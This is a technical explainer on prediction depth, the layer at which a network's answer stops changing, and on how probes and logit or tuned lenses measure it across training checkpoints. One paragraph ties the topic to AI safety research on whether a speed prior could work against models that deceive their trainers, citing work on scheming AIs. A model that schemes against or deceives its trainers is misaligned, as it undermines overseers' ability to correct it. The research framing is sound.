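# How the depth at which examples are resolved changes over the course of neural network training

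## What it means for an example to settle at a layer

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an answer by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. Researchers can read off a provisional answer partway up the stack. An input settles at the layer where this provisional answer matches the final one and stops changing. Some inputs settle after a few layers, and others settle only near the top. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, found that in trained image classifiers, the inputs that settle in early layers are, on average, the ones the network learned early in training. This finding describes where inputs settle once training is over, so it doesn't show whether training moves them toward earlier or later layers.

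### Layers, hidden states and checkpoints

The hidden state is the vector of numbers a network holds for an input after a given layer. In an image classifier, the first layer computes its hidden state from the pixels, and the last layer produces a score for each possible class. A language model processes tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a small language model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and 28 layers. After each layer, the model holds a vector of 1,536 numbers for the token it is processing. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. A forward pass is one complete run from the input through the last layer.

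The arithmetic in each layer depends on weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Training feeds the network small batches of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Each adjustment is one training step, and the usual procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, which lets researchers run the network as it was then. Pythia 12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights, has 143 evenly spaced public checkpoints.

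A hidden state has to be translated into an answer. One way to do this is with a probe, a simple classifier that reads an answer from the hidden state at one layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many places in a network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, their probes misclassified 94 percent of validation images after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last. For language models, the usual tool is a lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state to get a guess at the next token.

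Probes can classify examples correctly even from the layers of an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio measured probe error rates that fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across layers whose weights were still random. Probe results from early in training therefore include some accuracy that training did not produce.

### The settling layer

Error rates like these are averages over a whole dataset, whereas the settling layer is defined for each example. It is the earliest layer from which the answer read out no longer changes.

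In a hypothetical 12-layer image classifier, probes after layers 1 and 2 classify a photograph of a small garden bird as "frog." The photograph settles at layer 3 because the probe there predicts "bird," and so does every later one, up to the output.

In another example, a 12-layer language model is given the words "Twinkle, twinkle, little." The lens's prediction is "the" after each of the first three layers, "star" after layer 4, "girl" after layers 5 and 6, and "star" from layer 7 to the end. Although the right word first appears at layer 4, the example settles at layer 7 because only the last change counts.

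The idea goes by several names. Baldock and colleagues call their version of it prediction depth, and they count an example as settled at layer 0 if a probe on the raw input already gives the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the term to language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) describes it as the layer at which the model "commits to its answer." That phrase is handy but a little misleading, because nothing in the network marks the moment. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of 24-layer networks for tabular data, calls it "stabilization depth" and points out that it can be identified only in retrospect. If the answer at layer 7 is "star," nobody can tell whether it will last until layers 8 through 12 have run.

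The layers above the settling layer can still increase the margin behind the predicted class. Baldock and colleagues followed easy images through ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, and found that the probes predicted the same class at every layer while the share of votes for that class kept rising.

An example can also settle on a wrong class. For instance, ResNet18 confuses birds in flight against a blue sky with airplanes. When Baldock and colleagues kept such a picture out of the training set, the network tended to settle on a wrong class in its early layers. When they included the picture in training with its label "bird," the picture settled late. The depth at which an example settles can therefore depend on whether the network trained on it.

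### Iteration learned

The other quantity concerns training steps instead of layers and comes from *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018). The paper tracked whether a network classified each training example correctly as training went on. It called a change from wrong to right a learning event and a change from right to wrong a forgetting event. Forgetting was common on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where only 31.3 percent of the training images stayed right after their first learning event in all five training runs. On the much easier handwritten digits of MNIST, the share was 91.7 percent.

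So the first correct answer is a poor guide to when a network has learned an example for good. Baldock and colleagues therefore adapted the idea, defining an example's iteration learned as the training step from which the network's output for it stays equal to its final answer. If the network outputs "cat" for the garden bird at step 500, "bird" at step 600, "cat" again at step 800, and "bird" from step 1,000 until training ends, the iteration learned is 1,000. An example whose output never changes from its value at the random start has an iteration learned of 0.

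Baldock and colleagues also changed what each output is compared with, from the true label used by Toneva and colleagues to the finished network's output. An example therefore counts as learned once the network's output for it stops changing, even if that output is wrong. A bird that the finished network classifies as an airplane has no lasting learning event by Toneva and colleagues' definition, but it does have an iteration learned, which is the step from which the output stayed "airplane." The change also makes the measure usable for images outside the training set.

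Both definitions identify a last change. The grid below shows how they are related, using the invented garden bird as an example, with a readout after every third layer. Each checkpoint's settling layer is defined relative to that checkpoint's own output, shown under layer 12.

| Checkpoint (step) | After layer 3 | After layer 6 | After layer 9 | After layer 12 (output) | Settling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
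| 500 | frog | cat | cat | cat | 6 |
| 1,000 | frog | bird | bird | bird | 6 |
| 10,000 | frog | bird | bird | bird | 6 |
| 200,000 (finished) | bird | bird | bird | bird | 3 |

Reading down the output column gives the iteration learned, and reading along the bottom row gives the settling layer in the finished network. A researcher also needs the rest of the grid to tell whether the settling layer moved during training.

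### Three questions

Much of the confusion around this subject comes from running together three questions:

- In the finished network, do the examples learned early have shallower settling layers than the examples learned late?
- Does the average settling layer over a set of examples move during training?
- Does the settling layer of one and the same example move during training?

The published comparisons of learning order with depth mostly examine the finished network. Belrose and colleagues, for instance, used Pythia 12B's answers at all 143 checkpoints to compute the iteration learned, but they applied their lens only to the last checkpoint. That is a sensible way to test whether two measures of difficulty agree, but it gives no information about depth earlier in training.

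For example, the 12-layer classifier might train on three photographs, learning A, the garden bird, at step 1,000, B at step 10,000 and C at step 100,000. In the finished network, A settles at layer 3, B at layer 7 and C at layer 11. Two different histories could have led to this result. They differ in where the photographs settled at an early checkpoint, step 500.

| Photograph | Step learned | Layer at step 500, falling history | Layer at step 500, rising history | Layer in the finished network |
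|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 100,000 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average | | 9.3 | 4 | 7 |

The usual statistic for comparing learning order with depth is a rank correlation, which depends only on the two orderings, not on the distances. It is 1 if the orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In both histories, the order of learning and the order of final depth are A, B, C, so the correlation is exactly 1. But in the falling history, A and B moved three layers shallower and C moved one, while in the rising history, A, B and C moved one, three and five layers deeper.

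The two histories differ in the layer numbers themselves, measured at more than one checkpoint. Computing the correlation again at step 500 would not distinguish them. The photographs are already in the same order at that step in both histories, so that correlation is also 1.

The average needs the same care, even though it does use layer numbers from different times. Suppose the network has learned photograph A by step 1,000, B by step 10,000 and C by step 100,000, and that they stay at layers 3, 7 and 11 from the moment they are learned. A researcher who averages over the photographs learned so far will get 3, then 5, then 7 at those steps. The average rises only because the deeper examples are added later, which is called a composition effect. Keeping the set of examples fixed removes this effect, but the average can still hide movement. If A drops from layer 7 to layer 3 while B climbs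 from layer 3 to layer 7, their average can stay at 5 throughout. Only tracking each example individually shows whether it moved.

### Why it matters where an answer settles

A standard network runs every layer on every input, even when probes show that the answer settled early, so early settling saves no computation. Kaplan illustrates this with a language model, which uses exactly as much computation for the word "the" in the middle of a stock phrase as for the final digit of a calculation.

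There are exceptions, such as early-exit systems, but engineers have to build them. In these systems, a small trained readout at an intermediate layer predicts a token, and the system skips the remaining layers if the readout's confidence is high enough. Kaplan tested this halfway up the 28-layer model. By his measure of agreement with the full model, 96 percent of the tokens in answers to arithmetic word problems could exit there, compared with 8 percent in explanations written in Chinese. But early exit also reduced accuracy, which the agreement measure did not capture. Three models that each answered sixty arithmetic questions correctly when run in full got between 10 and 28 of them right with early exit.

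In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, Mohammed (2026) instead put learned gates between the layers of very small language models, with about 5 to 6 million weights, so that training could reduce a layer's contribution for any given token. He initially set the gates to hold back about 27 percent of the contributions they controlled. After training with no penalty on depth, they held back about a quarter. Mohammed takes this as a sign that the ordinary training objective is enough to teach the network to skip work, but the evidence is weaker than that, because training left the gates roughly where they began, if anything slightly more open.

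In a standard network, then, an answer that settles at layer 3 takes as much computation as one that settles at layer 11, so saving computation is not a reason for training to favor the earlier layer. Whether training favors it anyway is a question in AI safety, where some researchers hope that a speed prior, a preference for solutions that need less computation, would work against models that spend extra computation on deceiving their trainers. A reader commenting on the post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* pointed to research suggesting that SGD "already implements a minimal depth inductive bias," meaning a built-in tendency toward solutions that use few layers. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* also leaves open that SGD might favor speed apart from anything speed contributes to reward. The garden bird in the grid illustrates what one direct sign of such a tendency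 would look like. The output was already "bird" at step 1,000 and never changed afterward, but by the end of training the answer had moved from layer 6 to layer 3.

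## How the settling layer is measured and what distorts it

The grid for the garden bird did not show how its provisional answers were obtained. In practice, different readouts can give different settling layers for the same example. Image studies mostly use nearest-neighbor probes or a related measure called effective depth. Language-model studies use the logit lens or the tuned lens.

### Nearest-neighbor probes

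A nearest-neighbor probe has no weights to train. To classify a photograph at layer 5, it compares the photograph's hidden state after that layer with those of the training photographs, finds the k closest, and takes a majority vote of their labels. Baldock and colleagues used k = 30. When they tried k = 3 and k = 10 on VGG16, another standard image classifier, the probe accuracies changed no more than they do between training runs with different random starts.

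They put probes on the raw input, at chosen points through the network, and after the softmax, which is the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. Write cₗ(x) for the class that the probe at layer l gives to example x, and ŷ(x) for the network's own output. The prediction depth is then

D(x) = the smallest l such that cₘ(x) = ŷ(x) for every m ≥ l.

The easiest way to compute a depth by hand is to start at the output and work down. The table shows invented votes for one photograph in a small classifier whose output is "bird."

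| | Input (0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Softmax (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for bird | 9 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 22 | 27 | 30 |
| Votes for cat | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Votes for frog | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe's answer | frog | bird | cat | bird | bird | bird | bird |

The probes at layers 6, 5, 4 and 3 all agree with the output, and the probe at layer 2 doesn't, so the prediction depth is 3. But the vote at layer 2 was close. If two of the 13 cats among the neighbors had been birds, "bird" would have won there by 13 to 11, and the depth would have been 1. A small change in the hidden states can therefore move one example by two layers, which is a reason to repeat training runs before drawing strong conclusions from a single example's movement.

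Depth is measured in probes, so its scale depends on where researchers put them. In VGG16, Baldock and colleagues probed after every convolution (a layer that scans an image for local patterns) and after the softmax, which gives a maximum depth of 14. In ResNet18 they probed after whole blocks of layers, so a depth of 8 doesn't mean the same thing in the two networks.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

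Because each layer of a language model adds to the hidden state, the final hidden state is a sum. Write hₗ for the hidden state after layer l, Rₗ for the total that the layers above l go on to add, and U for the output matrix, which turns a hidden state into one score per token. The model's final scores are

scores = LayerNorm(hₗ + Rₗ) · U,

where LayerNorm is a step that rescales the vector. The logit lens sets Rₗ to zero:

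LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) · U.

The logit lens shows what the model would output if the layers above a given layer added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers. Some very early layers gave nonsense, but the guesses often became sensible well before the last layer. In a passage where "model with 175" was followed by "billion", the guess was "million" at intermediate layers and a comma at the end. When the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, however, that word became the top guess only in the last few layers.

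The same post explains why the lens might not have worked. A network could rotate its hidden states by an arbitrary angle at every layer and perform the same computation, as long as each layer compensated for the rotation. Applying the output matrix to the intermediate vectors would then produce nonsense. However, GPT-2's layers seem to use roughly the same coordinates. nostalgebraist attributes this to each layer adding to the previous layer's output and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favors many small changes over a few big ones.

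The tuned lens doesn't rely on shared coordinates. Before applying the output layer, it passes the hidden state through an affine map, which multiplies it by a matrix Aₗ and adds a vector bₗ:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LayerNorm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) · U.

The matrix translates from the coordinates at layer l into the ones the output layer expects, and the vector can make up for whatever the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues froze the language model and trained one such map per layer, so that the lens's probabilities matched the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the final output gives token v the probability p(v) and the lens gives it qₗ(v), the divergence in bits is

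KL(p ‖ qₗ) = Σ p(v) · log₂[p(v) / qₗ(v)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "star" 0.8 and "girl" 0.2, and the lens gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is about 0.28 bits.

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether right or wrong. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned, as it can when a probe is trained on the true answers.

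### Effective depth

The effective depth is a single number for a network and its training set. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, defined it using a classifier with one reference point per class. At layer l, average the hidden states of all the training examples with label c to get that class's center, μₗ(c). Then assign every training example to the class with the nearest center:

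ĉₗ(x) = the class c that minimizes ‖hₗ(x) − μₗ(c)‖.

Let errₗ be the share of training examples for which ĉₗ(x) differs from the true label. For a chosen tolerance ε,

effective depth = the smallest l with errₗ ≤ ε, or the last layer L if there is no such l.

The effective depth can be far from the average prediction depth. Suppose 94 of 100 photographs lie nearest to their own class center from layer 3 onward, and the other six do so only from layer 9. With ε = 0.05 the effective depth is 9, because the error at layers 3 to 8 is 6 percent. With ε = 0.10 it is 3. The average layer at which the photographs reach their own centers is about 3.4 in both cases.

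The settling layer is also defined as the first layer that meets the tolerance, even if later layers do not. Prediction depth, by contrast, requires every later probe to agree.

### Errors in the lens readings

The logit lens can be badly biased. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the probability it gives each token over a large sample of text, then comparing these averages with those from the final output. For the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens typically gives the model's usual tokens about a sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

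On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the latest input token in more than half the layers. Given "Twinkle, twinkle, little," a lens with this fault would return "little" layer after layer. The example would then appear to settle late even if the model had computed "star" many layers earlier. Bias can also make examples seem to settle too early. This happens to examples whose final answer is "the" if the lens gives that word too much probability.

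Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The logit lens ignores the average of what the later layers add, which need not be zero. The statistics of the hidden states also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions that vary so much that they dominate the others, which drift more gradually. The tuned lens can correct for both causes, and its readings were much less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens's.

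The logit lens can place the settling layer too late because it fails to decode an answer, but the tuned lens can place it too early because it is trained to match the model's final output. Suppose the hidden state after layer 3 records only that the text is a nursery rhyme, and the model retrieves the word "star" at layer 7. If the training text contains enough nursery rhymes, the tuned lens's map for layer 3 can learn to turn "nursery rhyme" into "star." The lens would then show the answer four layers before the model retrieved it.

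Both lenses can also miss information that later layers turn into the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from one token's position to another. Some heads write a vector that points toward the answer only after a later nonlinear part of the network transforms it. A score based on either lens ranks these heads too low. The paper's remedy is activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its value from a different input to see whether the model's answer changes.

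*MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained map with the average Jacobian from a layer to the top of the network. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final hidden state responds to a small change in each number at that layer. Researchers estimate the average once, on web text. Because they don't fit it to the model's answers, it has less opportunity to learn shortcuts like the one from "nursery rhyme" to "star." The lens still applies the same linear map to every input, so it can't capture a transformation that varies between inputs.

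### Comparing one checkpoint with another

Applying a readout at several checkpoints, and not only to a finished network, creates further problems.

The first is the choice of reference answer, which is compared with each layer's readout. It can be the checkpoint's own output, the finished network's output or the true label. In the invented example below, this choice changes the direction of the result. The example uses a photograph of a bird, which the finished network classifies correctly.

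| Checkpoint | After layer 3 | After layer 6 | After layer 9 | After layer 12 (output) | Settling layer, compared with own output | Settling layer, compared with "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | cat | cat | cat | cat | 3 | none, counted as 12 |
| Finished | cat | cat | bird | bird | 9 | 9 |

The photograph's settling layer moved deeper, from 3 to 9, when measured against each checkpoint's own output, but shallower, from 12 to 9, when measured against the finished network's output. Both results come from the same eight readouts. They differ because the early network settled within a few layers on an answer that changed with further training.

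The second result also depends on how a researcher treats examples for which no layer qualifies. Counting them at the last layer follows the rule that Galanti and colleagues use for effective depth. If these examples are left out, the set of measured examples grows during training, and that change in composition could itself affect the result.

From the iteration learned onward, a checkpoint's output matches the finished network's output by definition, so using either as the reference gives the same settling layer. If that output is correct, using the true label also gives the same layer. Changes in the settling layer are therefore much easier to interpret after the iteration learned than before it, when the output is still changing.

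A second problem is that a partly trained network may have no stable answer to locate. Because of forgetting events, an output at a single early checkpoint can be temporary. Very early in training, the output may hardly depend on the input. For example, a language model that has learned only how common each word is gives the same probabilities after every text. A tuned lens can match this output with the constant vector bₗ alone, ignoring the hidden state. Every example would then appear to settle at the bottom of the network, even though the model hasn't yet learned to process anything.

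Effective depth, by contrast, equals L, the last layer, until the error at some layer falls to ε. If the error starts above ε at every layer, effective depth starts at its maximum, and its first change can only be a drop. That drop may show only that the network has begun to fit its training data.

Nearest-neighbor probes also work poorly at early checkpoints. Baldock and colleagues assign no depth to an example if the probe after the softmax disagrees with the network's output. In their fully trained networks, this affected fewer than 1 example in 10,000. But the probe's prediction is a vote among the true labels of training images, and an untrained network's output is unrelated to those labels. With ten equally common classes, the probe and the output would agree only about one time in ten, so the rule would discard most examples.

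A third problem is that a lens fitted to one checkpoint may give wrong readings at another, for the reason nostalgebraist gave about rotated layers. If training changes the coordinates of the hidden states, an old lens will translate them badly even when the answer is there. Belrose and colleagues tested lenses across two models, though not across training checkpoints. They applied lenses fitted to LLaMA 13B, an open language model, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general text, the mismatch with Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with lenses fitted to Vicuna itself. On a set of chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

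That is encouraging for checkpoints close together near the end of training. It is much weaker evidence for checkpoints as far apart as steps 500 and 100,000, because a network changes far more between those steps than it does when developers turn a finished model into a chat model.

Fitting a new lens at each checkpoint is safer, and the amount of computation is manageable. Belrose and colleagues report that fitting a full set of maps takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, all 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B would take less than six days. But if the lens fits some checkpoints better than others, that variation could itself produce a trend. To rule this out, a researcher would need to report the lens's error at every checkpoint.

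A stronger probe also gives an earlier settling layer. Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, a trained linear classifier, in place of the nearest-neighbor vote. On VGG16 with the CIFAR-10 photographs, it separated the training images perfectly after the first convolution. With that probe, every training image the network gets right would settle at layer 1 or earlier, leaving no differences in depth to study. They chose nearest-neighbor probes, whose accuracy stays lower until the classes have formed separate clusters. The choice is reasonable, but the settling layer still depends partly on the probe, so depths from two studies are comparable only if both used the same one.

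### Whether the network uses the answer that a probe reads

A more basic objection to all of these readouts is that accuracy should rise with depth in any layered model, whether or not the model keeps a provisional answer. In an image classifier, for example, lower layers might detect lines, middle layers might combine lines into curves and eyes, and upper layers might combine eyes into faces. A probe can recognize a person more easily from eyes than from lines, so its accuracy will rise steadily even if no layer before the last contains anything like a guess. On this view, the settling layer marks where the features become good enough for the probe, and the network may not have even a provisional answer there.

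If successive layers update one shared representation of the answer, a lens fitted at layer 10 should still work at layer 12. Belrose and colleagues found that lenses usually did transfer this way in Pythia 12B, with only a modest loss between neighboring layers. The loss grew as the statistics of the hidden states diverged (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the loss and the similarity of those statistics). They also removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, and found that removing the first did serious damage but removing any other barely changed the model's predictions. Both results fit a model that refines a guess in small steps, but they don't prove it, since a network could carry features upward in fixed coordinates without those features amounting to a guess.

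A probe can also detect information that doesn't reach the network's output. Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fit one type of difficulty, settling late when the network hasn't trained on them and early when it has. ResNet18 classified 25 percent of them correctly when they weren't in its training set, while the nearest-neighbor probe at layer 4 classified 98 percent correctly. These images are an extreme group, so the gap is not typical in size, but it shows that later layers can override a correct answer that the probe could already recover.

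Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found something similar in language models. They gave six open models long strings of letters, such as "F Q V F Q," from 40 random processes. Each process moves between hidden states that affect which letter comes next, so the best possible prediction is known exactly. They then trained tuned lenses to match this ideal prediction instead of the model's output. For most combinations of model and process, the lens came closer to the ideal than the model's final output did, so the hidden states held useful information that the output didn't fully reflect. They warn that a lens trained this way may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use.

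In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

Causal tests, in which researchers change the hidden state and watch the output, address the objection that the lens may be using information the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues first searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens. They erased a direction by replacing its value with the average over many texts, and measured how much the lens's prediction changed. Then they erased the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. They saw no direction that had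 a strong effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to the same change. They took the ten most important directions at each layer of Pythia 160M, swapped in their values from an unrelated text, and compared the shift in the lens's prediction with the shift in the model's output. The two shifts were more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and more alike in later layers than in earlier ones. The evidence for the lens is thus weakest in the early layers, and a claim that an example settles early depends most on the lens's predictions there.

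Balcells and colleagues also ran causal tests. For each process, a predictor has to track how likely each hidden state is, and a linear probe could read these probabilities from the models' early-to-middle layers onward. When the researchers overwrote the probabilities with a different set, the models' predictions shifted toward what the new probabilities implied, and edits in the final third of the layers worked best. Inserting random probabilities did not produce the intended shift. When they edited earlier layers, the later layers appeared to undo the change and restore the original prediction. They caution that part of the effect might come from directions that encode the next letter directly, so the tests don't establish exactly which information the models use.

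These tests answer the strongest version of the objection, since the information the lenses read overlaps with what the models use. But they don't show that an answer is fixed at the layer from which it stays readable. In the letter experiments, the information was readable well before the layers where changing it had the most effect. If a lens shows an example's settling layer falling from 9 to 6 between two checkpoints, the answer may have become easier to read at layer 6 while the model still depends on layers 7 to 9 to keep it in place. A researcher could check by overwriting the answer after layer 6 at both checkpoints. If the output follows the edit only at the later checkpoint, the model has come to rely on layer 6.

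## Learning order and settling layer in trained image classifiers

The evidence that early-learned images settle in early layers comes mainly from experiments that Baldock and colleagues published in 2021. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. An MLP connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors.

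They trained each network on four datasets, with 250 models for each of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. Each model trained on a random 90 percent of the training images, and the other 10 percent were held out. Each image was therefore held out from about 25 of the 250 models. None of the models used data augmentation, which means flipping or cropping training images to add variety.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, ResNet18 | Accuracy, VGG16 | Accuracy, MLP | Correlation of depth with iteration learned (VGG16, held-out images) |
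|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | pictures of clothing | 93% | 93% | 90% | 0.79 |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 95% | 95% | 85% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR10 | small photographs in 10 classes | 83% | 83% | 59% | 0.70 |
| CIFAR100 | small photographs in 100 classes | 56% | 45% | 29% | 0.83 |

The rows list the datasets in order of increasing average prediction depth in ResNet18. This order matches most people's sense of which task is harder, and Baldock and colleagues used it as a check on the measure. As a second check, they looked at images from the two extremes and found that those that settled at the input were typical members of their class, while those that settled only at the softmax were mislabeled or confusing to look at.

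### How strong the correlation is

The correlations in the last column are Pearson coefficients, which measure how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Depth accounts for about half of the variation in iteration learned on CIFAR10 and about 69 percent on CIFAR100, so many examples can still depart from the trend.

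In an appendix, Baldock and colleagues report a similar relationship for all three architectures and all four datasets, for both held-out and training images. They averaged each image's depth and iteration learned over many models, then computed the rank correlation between the averages. They don't say whether the coefficients in the table were also computed from averages. If so, the coefficients overstate how well depth tracks learning order within a single network, because averaging removes the noise between training runs.

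That noise is considerable. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared ten ways of scoring an image's difficulty, including iteration learned but not prediction depth. They ranked the images by scores averaged over five runs, then did the same with five other runs. Between the two rankings, the median image moved by 3 to 10 percent of the dataset, depending on the score, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places among the 50,000 training images. Scores for hard images generally varied more between runs than scores for easy ones.

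On CIFAR100, VGG16 classifies only 45 percent of images correctly, so more than half of the held-out images used to compute the highest coefficient probably settled on a wrong class. On Fashion MNIST, the large majority of images settle at the input, so the coefficient of 0.79 depends heavily on the minority that settle later.

An image's depth is fairly stable across networks. Baldock and colleagues found that it correlates strongly between networks trained from different random starts. Depths also agree between architectures, more closely between ResNet18 and VGG16 than between VGG16 and the MLP. Baldock and colleagues suggest that this is because ResNet18 and VGG16 are both convolutional.

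Learning order is similarly stable. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks of different architectures start by learning the same examples, after which the more powerful network may go on to learn others. To test whether any learning method would learn typical images before odd ones, they also trained AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, in this case linear ones. Its learning order had only a low correlation with that of neural networks on the same data. The shared order also disappeared on some synthetic datasets, so it seems to depend on both the kind of learner and the data.

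Still, agreement over a whole dataset can hide large differences for single images. Kwok and colleagues found that the difficulty of many images differed between architectures by a statistically significant amount. For most of the difficulty scores, eight well-chosen images were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 without error.

The same study gives a baseline for judging the coefficients of 0.70 to 0.83. Its ten difficulty scores have quite different formulas, yet after averaging over runs, every pair correlated above 0.6. One weighted combination of the scores, their first principal component, accounted for about 85 percent of the variation. Kwok and colleagues say this tempers claims that a particular score predicts others especially well, and they cite Baldock and colleagues as an example. The comparison is rough, since Kwok and colleagues used rank correlations and scored only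 training images. But it suggests that almost any two sensible measures of difficulty would correlate at about this level, so the coefficients alone are weak evidence of a special connection between layers and training steps.

### Agreement between models, accuracy and margins

Separately trained models also tend to disagree on images that settle late. Baldock and colleagues measured this for each image using the roughly 25 models that had not trained on it. The consistency score is the share of those models that classify the image correctly. The consensus class is the class that most of them output, and the consensus-consistency score is the share that output it.

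Suppose 20 of 25 models classify a held-out image of a garden bird as "bird." The image's consistency score and consensus-consistency score are both 0.8. If 24 of 25 models classify an image of a bird in flight as "airplane" and one classifies it as "bird," the consistency score is 0.04, but the consensus-consistency score is 0.96.

The lower limit on consensus-consistency falls nearly linearly as depth increases. Almost every model gives the same answer for images with a low average depth, but models may agree or disagree on images with a high average depth. The depth of a test image in even one ResNet18 predicted how well 24 other ResNet18 models agreed about that image.

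Images that settle early are also more likely to be classified correctly, mostly because answers that many models share are usually right. The bird in flight is an exception, since it settles early in nearly all the models but on the same wrong class.

Margins measure how close an image is to getting a different answer. The output margin is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would change the predicted class. Finding that change exactly is expensive, so Baldock and colleagues estimated it as

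input margin ≈ the smallest value, over all other classes j, of |zᵢ − zⱼ| / ‖∇ₓ(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖,

where zᵢ is the score of the predicted class, zⱼ is the score of class j, and the denominator is how fast the gap between the two changes as the pixels change. If "bird" leads "cat" by 6 and the gap closes by 3 for each unit of change in the pixels, the margin against "cat" is about 2.

For VGG16 on CIFAR10, a test image's average depth over 25 models had a correlation of −0.70 with its average output margin and −0.69 with its average input margin, with both margins on a logarithmic scale. Images that settle late are therefore usually close to a decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get different answers. Margins varied more among images that settle early, so a shallow depth is less useful than a deep one for estimating the exact margin. These are again measurements of finished networks,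 but the paper also includes an experiment that shrinks the margins by changing the loss function, which a later section covers.

### Four kinds of difficulty

An image's depth can depend on whether the model trained on it, so Baldock and colleagues took separate averages of its depth when it was in the training set and when it was held out, and named the four extreme combinations. Their examples are CIFAR10 images of birds, with depth measured in ResNet18.

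| Depth when held out | Depth when in the training set | Name | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | birds in flight against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The two depths are usually similar when the consensus class is correct but can differ widely when it is wrong, as it nearly always is for birds in flight. Such a bird settles late when it is in the training set because the network has to separate it from the airplanes it resembles. Mislabeled photographs behave the same way.

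Ostriches show the reverse pattern. When a model has not trained on an ostrich picture, the early probes favor "bird" with moderate confidence, but later layers change the prediction to another class. The final prediction, which is usually wrong, appears late, so the picture has a high prediction depth. When the same picture is in the training set, the model easily connects it to other birds and its prediction settles early. Pictures in the last row start with low confidence in every class. Later layers settle on the consensus class with moderate confidence, and that class is correct for a sizable share of these pictures.

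An image can therefore be "easy" in several senses, which usually go together but don't have to. Its output may stop changing early in training, it may settle in an early layer, separate models may agree on it, or models may classify it correctly. For models that haven't trained on it, an image of a bird in flight settles in an early layer and the models agree on its class, but they misclassify it. For models that have trained on it, the image is also hard by depth, settling in a late layer. A comparison of learning order with depth has to measure both on the same data split, as Baldock and colleagues did, to avoid mixing these cases.

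The held-out depth and the training depth come from different finished models, so they do not show how an image's depth changed within one model. The table suggests that training might move some images deeper, such as the bird in flight, and others shallower, such as the ostrich, but only repeated measurements during training could confirm this.

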